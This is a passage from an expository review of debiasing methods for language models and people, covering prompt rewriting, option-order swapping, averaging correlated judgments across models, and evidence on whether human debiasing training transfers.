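Rewriting also could not stop the model's earlier decisions from anchoring later ones, because the earlier decisions were part of the conversation. Echterhoff and colleagues instead had the models review all their decisions at the end. The two Llama 2 models changed 40 and 52 percent of them, which suggests inconsistency more than correction. Judging each student in a separate conversation would have kept the earlier decisions out.

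*Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called self-adaptive cognitive debiasing, which divides the work into smaller steps. The model checks the prompt sentence by sentence, names the type of any bias it finds and rewrites the prompt to remove it. It repeats these steps until it finds no bias, then answers.

To test this, Lyu and colleagues added sentences favoring the wrong answer to questions about finance, medicine and law. One was a claim that most people chose the wrong option, another was a claim that 70 percent of the answers in the set were that option, and a third was a threat of severe punishment for picking the right option if it turned out to be wrong. Some prompts contained several of these. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three subjects and all types of prompt.

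| Model | No remedy | Warning | Self-help | Self-adaptive debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 44 | 52 | 58 | 83 |
| GPT-4o | 48 | 60 | 90 | 93 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58 | 61 | 82 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 60 | 67 | 83 |

Rewriting worked far better than warning, and the extra steps helped the weaker models most. The gap between them was largest when several biasing sentences appeared together. In that case, GPT-4o got none of the medical questions right, with or without a warning, but it got 77 percent right with self-help and 88 percent with the longer method.

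In further tests on GPT-3.5, leaving out the step of naming the bias lowered average accuracy by 9 to 21 points, depending on the subject. Most of the improvement came in the first round of rewriting. Later rounds together added 3 to 9 points, mainly on prompts with several biases.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work on ordinary prompts. Each bias came from a separate sentence that a model could delete without changing the question, but in a real loan application, the biasing detail may be part of the evidence. The inserted sentences also always pointed to the wrong answer, so deleting them could only help. A harder test would include questions on which the majority is right and knows something the model does not.

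### Swapping the order of options

Some biases come from the arrangement of a question rather than from specific words. In Echterhoff and colleagues' test, for example, students listed in the first two positions had a better chance of being selected than those in the last two. Deleting a sentence can't fix this, because one option has to come first. But a developer can ask the question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and combine the answers.

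Suppose a model slightly prefers answer A to answer B because of its content, by 0.5 logits, and adds 2 logits to whichever answer comes first:

- With A first, the total for A is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 logits, or a 92 percent chance of choosing A.
- With B first, the total for A is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 logits, or an 18 percent chance.
- The average is 0.5 logits, or 62 percent, which is the preference based on content.

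Averaging works here because the bias has opposite signs in the two runs. Asking twice in the same order would leave the bias unchanged. The biases cancel exactly only if position matters equally in both orders.

Many commercial models give only an answer, without probabilities. A developer can ask such a model to compare two answers twice, swapping their order the second time. If the model picks A both times, the developer can accept A. If it picks whichever answer comes first, the developer can record a tie or pass the case to a person. Asking twice is more informative than shuffling the order once, which would hide that position decided the answer.

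With four options, a developer can rotate the list so that each option appears once in each position. This takes four runs, compared with 24 for every possible order, but it does not balance which options appear next to each other. Reordering also does not correct biases unrelated to position, such as a preference for longer answers.

Showing a model each of the two orders in its own fresh conversation can correct a single decision, whereas showing them to different groups of people corrects the average choice but not any one person's.

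### Choosing what to hide

Order swapping requires little knowledge because every list has an order, but blinding and rewriting require someone to know which details cause a bias. A company that hides applicants' names may not think to hide the languages they speak, which swayed one of the models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested.

Removing a detail may also leave others that reveal it. The pronouns in the models' messages to their copies are an obvious example, but a résumé without a name or pronouns may still mention a women's college. Deleting everything related to gender could leave very little of the résumé. Even a neutral replacement may carry information, since a model could read "they" as a sign that the applicant is nonbinary.

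Other details are both biasing and relevant. A patient's sex should not affect how seriously a doctor takes their pain, but it does affect the normal range for some blood tests. A blinded answer is a good standard only when the hidden information should make no difference.

Christian and Mazor acknowledge that fairness sometimes requires knowing a fact that blinding would hide, and they suggest training models to choose what their blinded copies see. This would make the method more flexible, but the copy making the choice would already have read the biasing information. Even if its message never mentioned race, gender or the user, the copy could leave out facts that favor one side. A person reading the message would have to compare it with the original to notice what was missing.

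## Averaging many judgments

Averaging a model's answers to both orders of the options cancels a position bias. Ordinary averaging, such as taking the mean of several people's guesses or of 20 samples from a model, doesn't guarantee that biases cancel. It helps less the more the judgments share the same errors. People's errors overlap enough to limit the benefit, and language models' errors seem to overlap even more.

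### The error of an average

Suppose n judges estimate the same quantity. Each estimate differs from the true value by a bias b, which all the judges share, plus a random error. The random errors have mean zero and variance s², and those of any two judges have correlation r.

The error of the mean is then b plus the average of the n random errors. To find the variance of that average, add the n variances, s² each, and the n(n − 1) covariances between different judges, rs² each, then divide by n². This gives:

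expected squared error of the mean = b² + s²(1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

The table works this out for a shared bias of 8 and an s of 10.

| Number of judgments | Independent errors (r = 0) | Correlated errors (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 + 100 = 164 | 64 + 100 = 164 |
| 20 | 64 + 5 = 69 | 64 + 62 = 126 |
| Unlimited | 64 + 0 = 64 | 64 + 60 = 124 |

The bias adds 64 regardless of the number of judges. With a correlation of 0.6, all the judges share 60 of the 100 units of variance, and averaging cannot reduce these either. Averaging reduces only the other 40, which fall to 2 with 20 judges.

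Averaging n judgments with a correlation of r reduces the variance as much as averaging n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judgments. Twenty judgments with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 20 ÷ 12.4, or about 1.6, independent ones. This number never exceeds 1 ÷ r, however large n is.

Averaging does come with one guarantee, which Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, apply to language models:

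squared error of the mean = average squared error of the judges − average squared distance of the judges from their mean

Suppose a country has 1,100 libraries and two people guess 1,200 and 1,400. Their squared errors are 10,000 and 90,000, which average 50,000. The mean guess, 1,300, has a squared error of 40,000. The difference of 10,000 is the square of each guess's distance from the mean, 100. A square can't be negative, so the mean never has a larger squared error than the judges do on average, but it can be worse than the best judge, as it is here. If the guesses had been 1,000 and 1,200, their errors would have canceled because they are equal and in opposite directions.

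More disagreement does not necessarily make a crowd more accurate, because a wild guess increases the judges' average error as well as the spread of their estimates.

The important term for debiasing is b. If everyone in the United Nations experiment had seen the wheel stop at 65, adding more people would only have made the average estimate more stable, and it would still have been too high. If half had seen 10 and half 65, the two anchors would have pulled the average in opposite directions.

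### Crowds and second guesses in people

In the best-known example of a human crowd, Francis Galton's ox-weighing contest of 1906, individual guesses varied widely, but their mean was remarkably close to the true weight (Brenne and Meske, 2026, *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*). Such successes may overstate how much averaging helps. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) cites large analyses of professional forecasts in which the mean or median was often only modestly more accurate than a randomly chosen forecaster.

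Edward Vul and Harold Pashler showed in 2008 that averaging guesses can also help when they all come from one person. They asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, right away for some people and three weeks later for others. The table gives the average squared errors, which Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, computed from the original data.

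| Time of second guess | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right away | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Three weeks later | 542 | 610 | 447 |

The average was more accurate than either guess alone, especially after a delay. Second guesses were worse than first ones, so people had probably not looked up the answers in between. If the errors of the two guesses had been unrelated, the average would have scored about 300. The actual scores imply a correlation of about 0.70 for immediate second guesses and 0.55 for delayed ones, counting any constant bias as part of the correlation.

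Earlier attempts to repeat the immediate version had mixed results. Steegen and colleagues published their plan in advance, then ran a larger replication with 484 students in the immediate version. Averaging improved accuracy both right away and after three weeks.

In 2009, Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig tried to make the second guess more independent without a delay. Their participants first guessed the dates of historical events. Some then guessed again. Others had to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, work out what those reasons implied and make a new estimate. According to Boing Boing (2009), averaging in a plain second guess barely improved accuracy, while averaging in the more deliberate one improved it about half as much as averaging in another person's guess. *Could you be wrong* puts the benefit of the deliberate guess at roughly ten times that of a plain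 one, but such a ratio means little when the smaller benefit is close to zero.

This procedure resembles considering the opposite, except that people keep the first estimate and average it with the second. Averaging limits the error that a worse second estimate can introduce. If the first estimate was exactly right and the second is off by 20, the average is off by 10.

Averaging guesses from two people is still better than averaging two guesses from one person. In guessing contests at Dutch casinos, the average of many guesses from one person was barely more accurate than the average of two guesses from different people. The likely reason, according to Cosmos' *The voices outside your head make more sense than the ones inside*, is that averaging one person's guesses removes noise, while averaging across people also removes the biases peculiar to each of them.

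### Repeated samples from one model

Sampling a model repeatedly is more like asking one person many times than asking a crowd. With the same weights and prompt, every sample comes from the same probability distribution. Enough samples will give a precise estimate of the model's average answer, but that answer may be far from the truth.

A new conversation has one advantage over a three-week wait, because a model's draws in separate conversations are independent, whereas people may partly remember their first guess. But for any given question, the gap between the model's average answer and the truth is the same in every draw, so it acts as the bias b. The gap varies from question to question, so researchers who compare errors across many questions will see it as a correlation between samples.

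Brenne and Meske measured the benefit of averaging on eight estimation problems. They asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each question 30 times, then collected another 30 answers, ten from each model. The table shows the average error of single answers and the error of their mean, as percentages of the correct value.

| Question | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All three |
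|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of rebuilding New York's subway | 135 → 126 | 421 → 403 | 42 → 41 | 110 → 72 |
| Gasoline a car uses in its lifetime | 42 → 39 | 24 → 13 | 88 → 86 | 51 → 42 |
| Units of blood donated daily | 20 → 9 | 17 → 1 | 65 → 55 | 35 → 16 |
| Next year's share price of an unnamed retailer | 18 → 16 | 26 → 26 | 23 → 23 | 17 → 15 |
| Average of all eight questions | 34 → 29 | 70 → 61 | 34 → 32 | 33 → 22 |

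Averaging one model's answers removed between 8 and 14 percent of the error overall, compared with 34 percent for the mixed group. The reduction was smallest for Claude, whose share-price estimates were close together and all on the same side of the true price, so averaging them did not reduce the error.

The subway question shows why mixing models can help. The reference answer was $450 billion. Claude's median estimate was too low, at $278 billion. GPT-5's was too high, at $900 billion, as was Gemini's, at just over $1 trillion. Combining the estimates therefore partly canceled their errors.

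The mixed group also had some luck. Its answers came from fresh runs, and their average error on the subway question was 110 percent, compared with about 200 percent expected from the models' separate results. Gemini's own average was more accurate than the mixed group's on gasoline and blood donations. With only eight questions, the comparison is suggestive at best.

None of this removes a bias that every sample shares, such as the pull of an anchor in the prompt.

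### Several estimates in one answer

Asking for several estimates in one answer takes less compute than asking for each one separately. Jhang tested this in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* on anchoring, default options, and the base-rate, hindsight and conjunction problems. In each prompt, Jhang asked for either one number or five estimates with weights that added up to 1, then took the weighted average of the five.

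For example, GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2 percent chance that Tomasz, the birdwatcher from the earlier conjunction experiment, both drives a truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 percent, with a weighted average of 1.9 percent. When a model lists several estimates in one response, the earlier ones can influence the later ones, so they are even less like the independent judgments of a crowd than separate samples are.

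Before the main data collection, Jhang published the hypotheses and the smallest effects that would matter, such as 5 percentage points for probabilities. Preliminary tests ruled out some hypotheses, which left 45 tests on five of the set-ups. Eleven tests confirmed an effect in a particular direction, but only one of those effects was reliably larger than the smallest that would matter. Some of the 45 tests concerned only single answers, so not all 11 confirmed effects involve multiple estimates.

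The one large effect was harmful. The prompt stated that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100 percent. Asking gpt-oss-120b for five estimates moved its answers 10.7 points further from 100, while the same request moved Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers 4.2 points closer.

The anchoring results were also mixed, though Jhang reports them only descriptively. With five estimates, the anchoring index for random numbers fell from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B, which had been strongly anchored, but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b, which had hardly been anchored.

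In the four-model follow-up on written arithmetic, Jhang also separated the request for several estimates from the request for weights. The table gives average errors in percentage points. The last column shows the difference between answers to positively and negatively worded versions of the same facts.

| What the prompt asked for | Error on base-rate problems | Error on framing problems | Difference between wordings |
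|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Written arithmetic, then one number | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Five estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Five estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights raised all three error measures, by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points. Jhang also averaged the same estimates without using the weights, which changed the errors by less than 0.07 points. The harm therefore came almost entirely from the request for weights, which changed the estimates the models wrote, rather than from how Jhang combined them.

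Five weighted estimates did better than a single number on the framing problems, but only because Gemma 4 improved by 31.5 points. The other three models got worse by an average of 2.8 points. When a model can calculate the answer, writing out the arithmetic is a better use of the extra text than making four more guesses.

### Panels of different models

Models from different companies should make more varied errors than samples from one model. But they learn from much of the same text, and several studies have found that their errors overlap heavily.

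*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison. In one collection, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice among the wrong options. In a second collection, of 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected at random. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

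Random picking is too low a baseline for how often models choose the same wrong answer, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated judges would often choose them. But tempting options cannot easily explain why some pairs of models overlap more than others. Overlap was greater between models with the same developer, the same architecture or similar size, and also between more accurate models, even when these had different developers. If the pattern holds, models will share a larger proportion of their errors as they become more accurate.

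Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, three such forecasts are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. All three also overestimated the chance of "yes" by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging their forecasts would not remove this bias.

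Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among people, but some of the gap may come from measuring error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is either 0 or 1. If two strangers both give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads, both are 50 points too low when it lands heads and 50 points too high when it lands tails, so their errors correlate perfectly even though neither made a mistake.

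Tasks with an agreed answer avoid this problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, which would almost never happen with independent voters. The models' majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent.

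Panels of people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on this and two similar tasks. This comparison favors people, because Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing labels at random from the same annotations that defined the right answers.

Shared errors also matter when one model checks another, because the checker will approve a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that models used as checkers overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company. Panels of models did less well in these studies than the human research on crowds would suggest, but the modest gains from resampling were roughly what the research on second guesses predicted.

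### What lowers the correlation

The easiest ways of varying a model's answers seem to do little to make its errors more independent. Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and raised the temperature, which makes the choice of words more random. The nine votes were still equivalent to only 2.15 to 2.18 independent ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the errors more alike and lowered the figure to 1.94.

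Using models from different companies is not enough either. In Kohli's panel, pairs of models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Cutting the average correlation to 0.20 would make the nine votes equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes.

Averaging forecasts from models that were trained differently may help more. Aitchison and colleagues tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models, using 113 questions from a forecasting tournament. The best combination had two forecasts from a version of gpt-oss-120b fine-tuned on forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. On a scale where always answering 50 percent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, excluding Grok lowered the score by 1.7 points. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it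 by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. Grok ranked third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that unusual pretraining may explain this difference.

The paper concludes that the best combination never takes every forecast from one model, but its main comparison could not have shown otherwise, because it allowed at most three forecasts per model. Its separate tests of continuous mixtures are better evidence. Mixing GPT-5 and Gemini gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding the fine-tuned model gained about 2.7 points. These gains are exaggerated, though, because the best mixtures were chosen on the same questions used to score them.

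Another option is to use past questions to learn how much weight to give each model. Douven did this with 15 models and tested the result on 94 questions that were settled after the models' training data ended. A plain average had a Brier score of 0.313, and the best set of learned weights had a score of 0.241. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Models whose errors were less like the others' tended to get larger weights, and the weights had almost no relation to accuracy.

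This is weaker support for diversity than it appears, because a forecaster who answers 50 percent every time scores 0.25. The plain average was worse than that, and the learned weights were only slightly better. Much of the gain may have come from making overconfident forecasts more cautious. Douven also found that a simple formula with just two of the models scored 0.243, but that formula can only produce forecasts between 27 and 73 percent.

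Another approach, based on the formula for the error of an average, is to vary what the copies read. A developer could give half of them a high anchor and half a low one, or withhold from some a detail that may bias the answer, so that the bias no longer pushes every answer the same way. A developer could also easily try Herzog and Hertwig's instruction by having a fresh copy read the first estimate, assume it is wrong and give another. A fair test would compare the average of those two estimates with the average of two ordinary samples, and with the average of one estimate from each of two different models.

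Adding people to a panel of models should also help, though perhaps less than the low correlations among people suggest. Spiro compared average errors in five subject areas and found that human forecasts made before ChatGPT's release had a pattern of errors much like the models'. Five areas are too few to be sure, but because models learned from human writing, they may well share some of the errors that people would be added to correct.

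## Training people and how far it transfers

Training is meant to reduce each person's bias, which averaging judgments leaves unchanged, so that people later judge better without a warning, a rewritten question or a second opinion. Lessons of about an hour or less have reduced several biases for two or three months, at least on tests that resemble the lessons. Very few studies have checked whether people also apply what they learned outside the laboratory.

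### Near and far transfer

Transfer means that learning something in one situation improves performance in another. Transfer is called near when people improve on new problems that resemble the trained ones, and far when the new problems differ in domain, format or type of bias.

Psychologists have argued for a century about whether far transfer occurs. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blame the lack of progress on researchers who compared "apples and oranges". They list nine ways a test can differ from the training. Three concern content, such as whether people learned a fixed procedure or a general principle. The other six concern context. One example, from the website Global Cognition, is whether critical thinking learned from essays on literature carries over to essays in science or history.

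The table applies five of these differences to a student who has learned about base rates from the problem of the engineers and lawyers.

| What changes | A nearer test | A farther test |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Using a base rate when told to | Working out that a base rate matters |
| Domain | Another question about occupations | A medical test result |
| Time | The same afternoon | Three months later |
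| Setting | The same classroom | A clinic |
| Format | Another written question | A conversation with a patient |

A test can be near the training in one respect and far from it in another, so Barnett and Ceci think it is misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer.

Far transfer often fails because people do not recognize a familiar problem when its subject changes. According to *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, students often know a concept but do not realize that it applies in a new context. In Stanovich's terms, they do not notice that they need a rule they already have.

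How well people solve a logic problem depends a lot on its subject. In a classic puzzle, four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to check the rule that every A has a 4 on the opposite side. The right choice is A and 7, because only an A paired with a number other than 4 can break the rule. Most people get this wrong. But *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (Fong, Krantz and Nisbett, 1986) describes an experiment in which people had no trouble checking whether every sealed envelope had a 50-lire stamp, which requires the same logic.

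The benefits of long experience can also be limited to the field where it was gained. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, cite research showing that weather forecasters judge the chance of rain accurately but are overconfident about general knowledge.

### Early training in probability and statistics

In *Training for calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tried to teach people to give accurate probabilities. Participants made 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after every session. They improved a great deal, but almost all of the improvement came from the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with three sessions found the same pattern.

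People who learn this quickly may have learned only to adjust their numbers. Suppose someone who is 15 points too confident learns to subtract 15 from every probability. On a harder task, where they are 25 points too confident, they will still be 10 points too high. On an easy task, where they were 5 points too low, they will end up 20 points too low.

Fong and colleagues instead taught a principle, the law of large numbers, which implies that a large random sample usually resembles the population more closely than a small one. Some participants read a four-page explanation about drawing blue and red gumballs from an urn. Others saw three worked examples, all about objectively measurable events.

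Participants then answered 18 everyday problems in their own words. Six clearly involved chance, such as one about slot machines. Six involved objective facts, such as the repair records of two makes of car, and six involved personal impressions, such as a student's choice between two colleges. Each group of six included a problem with a large but biased sample, to identify people who applied the law where it did not help.

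Both kinds of training made people reason statistically more often and more competently. Those who had seen only examples about objective events improved just as much on the other kinds of problem. This is weaker evidence of transfer to new domains than it appears, because the trained participants' instructions mentioned that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems. Participants therefore did not have to recognize this for themselves, the step at which transfer usually fails.

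In another experiment, Fong and colleagues tested people outside the context of their training and still found a benefit, but the training was formal instruction in statistics. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett found large effects from graduate training in psychology and medicine. Extensive study can clearly change everyday reasoning, but few organizations can give their staff that much training to reduce bias.

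### A game compared with a video

Morewedge and colleagues tested much shorter training in two experiments. A US intelligence research agency funded the experiments and chose six biases that affect intelligence analysts. Participants in Pittsburgh either played a computer game for about 60 minutes or watched a 30-minute video. They took equivalent tests immediately before and after the training, and again online 8 weeks later in the first experiment or 12 weeks later in the second. Across both experiments, 481 people completed the laboratory sessions and 388 completed the follow-up.

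The game and the video both defined the biases, gave examples and suggested remedies, such as considering other explanations. The game also led players to make biased decisions. In the first game, they looked for a missing neighbor and had to judge people and test theories on limited evidence. At the end of each level, players learned how biased their answers had been and answered practice questions with immediate feedback. The game therefore used all four of Fischhoff's steps, while the video gave no feedback or coaching.

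In the first experiment, the game reduced the overall bias score by 46 percent immediately and 35 percent after 8 weeks, while the video reduced it by 19 and 20 percent. In the second, the game reduced it by 32 percent immediately and 24 percent after 12 weeks, while the video reduced it by 26 and 19 percent.

The next table gives the results for each bias, starting with the three from the first experiment. Each figure is the average reduction divided by the standard deviation of individual reductions, so it is higher when people improve by similar amounts. Social projection is the assumption that other people think and feel as we do.

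| Bias | Game, immediately | Game, later | Video, immediately | Video, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Representativeness | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| Social projection | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

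At the follow-up, the game had a clear advantage on every bias except anchoring and representativeness. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that personal feedback and practice explain this advantage. The game was also longer and taught some rules of logic and statistics, so the comparison does not isolate feedback. Length was probably not the main reason, though, because half of the players in the first experiment played only the first level, and the drop in their overall bias was not significantly smaller than for people who played the whole game. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had also found that the first round of feedback produced most of the improvement.

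Better knowledge of the biases does not explain the game's advantage either. Immediately after training, people who had watched the video were better at recognizing and naming biases than people who had played the game. The video group scored 69 out of 100 in the first experiment and 74 in the second, compared with 59 and 63 for the players.

The anchoring result is less certain than the others because the anchoring questions may not all measure the same thing. People's answers to different questions agreed so little that *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) calls the result meaningless. That goes too far, since a group's average bias can fall reliably even when a test ranks individuals poorly.

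### New question formats

The first experiment also tested whether training carried over to formats the game had not taught. The game taught three formats used to test for confirmation bias. One was the card puzzle. Another asked how to find out whether honey made a cake turn out well. The best test is to bake the cake again without honey and keep the other ingredients the same. The third asked which questions would show whether someone is an extravert. The tests covered these three formats and three others, such as judging from data whether two things go together.

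On the scale in the last table, the game's immediate effect was 0.78 for the taught formats and 0.79 for the untaught ones. After 8 weeks, the effects were 0.24 and 0.65. Changing the format therefore did little to weaken the effect. But this is far transfer only in format, because the bias was the same, people knew they were taking a test, and the immediate test took place in the same laboratory. Korteling and colleagues classify improvement on similar test items as near transfer.

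The benefit also lasted better on formats the game had never taught, which is odd. Some of the improvement may have come from taking the tests repeatedly, and the experiments had no untrained group to show how much. Korteling and colleagues describe another study in which people who had watched an unrelated video became less biased over eight weeks, but improved less than people who had played a debiasing game.

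Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2020), in *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning*, added an untrained group. They divided 277 people into four groups. One played the second game, another watched the video, a third watched a player's screen live throughout the game, and the untrained group took a five-minute break between the tests. Watching someone else play reduced bias more than taking the tests without training. People can therefore learn from feedback on another person's mistakes, although the researchers had expected this to help less than feedback on one's own.

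In two more experiments, Yoon and colleagues spent a few minutes teaching people to average their own estimate with someone else's. People who received an explanation of the rule and also watched someone else apply it followed the advice more than people who had only one of these lessons. But combining the lessons made estimates more accurate only when an algorithm had chosen advice that suited the rule.

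### An unannounced business case

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether training works when nothing reminds people of it. They offered the first game to business students at HEC Paris. In a separate course, with different teachers, the students solved a case about whether a racing team should enter a race despite a risk of engine failure. Nobody told them the case was related to the game.

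The case was modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, with no obvious pattern. Another showed the temperatures of races without a failure. Students could see that the engine would almost certainly fail in the cold weather on race day only if they compared the two graphs, and those who already favored racing had little reason to do so.

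Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72.2 percent chose to race, compared with 58.8 percent of the 182 who had. Sellier and colleagues originally described trained students as 29 percent less likely to race, but the journal's current abstract for *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gives 19 percent. That figure matches the data, since the difference of 13.4 percentage points is 19 percent of 72.2. Korteling and colleagues consider the 19 percent low, but they mistakenly treat it as the share of students who benefited, when the difference was about 13 students in 100.

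The students chose their own training sessions instead of being randomly assigned, and those who trained before the case formed the trained group. This group scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, either because more reflective students signed up earlier or because the game made them more reflective. The difference in decisions remained when Sellier and colleagues adjusted for these scores and students' grades. Among the 94 students who trained within three days of the case, 48 percent of those trained before it chose to race, compared with 73 percent of those trained after it. Early sign-up therefore probably does not explain the result.

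It is less clear how long the effect lasted. Among students who had trained up to 11 days earlier, 57 percent chose to race, compared with 63 percent of those who had trained at least 43 days earlier. The later group had only 57 students, so chance could easily explain the gap between its 63 percent and the untrained group's 72 percent.

It is also unclear what the students learned. Korteling and colleagues suspect that they may have learned a trick, looking for evidence against any hypothesis they are given, without becoming generally less inclined to favor their own beliefs. The students' written reasons do not settle this. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did (an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07), but not significantly more against it. They also paid no more attention to temperature, the evidence that should have changed their minds.

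In PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*, the researchers argue that their result addresses the worry that training makes people abandon useful rules of thumb. But a single case in which racing was the wrong choice cannot show whether training improved students' reasoning or just made them more cautious. The trained students were less confident in their decisions, although the effect remained after statistical adjustment for confidence. A better test would add a second version of the case in which the data favored racing, because good training should make students more willing to race there.

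### Other domains and other biases

Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, trained more than half of one European country's national risk analysts, along with master's students. The 40-minute training consisted of a lecture and the racing case as a group exercise. Afterwards, both groups showed less confirmation bias on questions about national risks, such as floods and terrorism, and on unrelated questions. But they took the test in the same room soon after the lesson, and the study again had no untrained group.

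The training also slightly reduced the bias blind spot, but how much a person's confirmation bias fell did not predict how much their blind spot fell.

Another study in the review by Korteling and colleagues targeted the recognition problem by having participants practice spotting the same bias in different situations. Four weeks later, they did better on a combined score for four statistical errors, including base-rate neglect, but showed no lasting improvement on the other biases. Among people trained on the statistical errors, 58 percent remembered making a real decision differently because of the practice, compared with 32 percent after a course that explained the biases and their remedies, though such memories are weak evidence of what people actually did.

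Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that tested people at least two weeks after training, or that secretly measured their behavior in a realistic new situation. They found only 12, and only the study by Sellier and colleagues measured behavior in a new situation. Games usually did better than videos, but in one experiment three games had lost any advantage over a video after 12 weeks, and in another study a game did no better than a slideshow. Korteling and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence that training substantially improves decisions in real life. *Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making* (2018), another systematic review, also identifies transfer to real life as a main challenge.

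### Predictions for language models

These results suggest four predictions about fine-tuning, the closest equivalent in language models to training people. The human evidence is stronger for some predictions than for others.

1. **Feedback works better than explanation.** A model fine-tuned on corrections of its own biased answers should improve more than one fine-tuned on an equal amount of text about the bias. The human results suggest a smaller difference for anchoring and representativeness.

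2. **A new format costs little.** A model that learns to resist a bias in multiple-choice questions should improve almost as much when it has to write a number or a paragraph. To test this, researchers would need to keep the bias and the subject the same and change only the format.

3. **A new domain costs more, especially without a reminder.** A model trained on business problems should improve less on medical ones. The human evidence is mixed, since Fong and colleagues and Heerma van Voss and colleagues found similar improvement across domains, but their participants had either a hint or a very recent lesson. Researchers could give a model the same medical problems with and without a sentence naming the relevant principle. If the sentence restores most of the lost improvement, the model had learned the principle but failed to recognize where it applied.

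4. **Training on one bias rarely reduces another.** This has the least direct support, because most of the human courses taught every bias that they measured. The test is simple for models. Researchers could fine-tune a model only on anchoring, then measure framing effects, base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy before and after.

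## Retraining models and how far it transfers

Someone who takes a course on bias has to remember the lesson later and notice when it applies, and this is where transfer usually fails. Fine-tuning avoids this step because it changes the weights that produce a model's answers. But the improvement can depend on details that a person would ignore, such as whether a misleading sentence comes before or after the answer options. Fine-tuning can also weaken useful behavior along with the bias.

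### What changing the weights does

Fine-tuning can use many thousands of examples, far more than a person could work through in a course. Developers can then copy the new weights to any number of machines, and every copy has the same change. An employer who runs a course has to teach each person separately, and some will learn more than others.

Developers can also undo the training exactly by putting back the old weights. Many train only a small set of added numbers, called an adapter, and leave the original weights alone, so removing the adapter restores the original model. However, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, found that merging adapters into the original models' rounded weights changed the results by more than a preset tolerance in 48 of 51 trained models. Developers should therefore test the exact version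 they plan to release.

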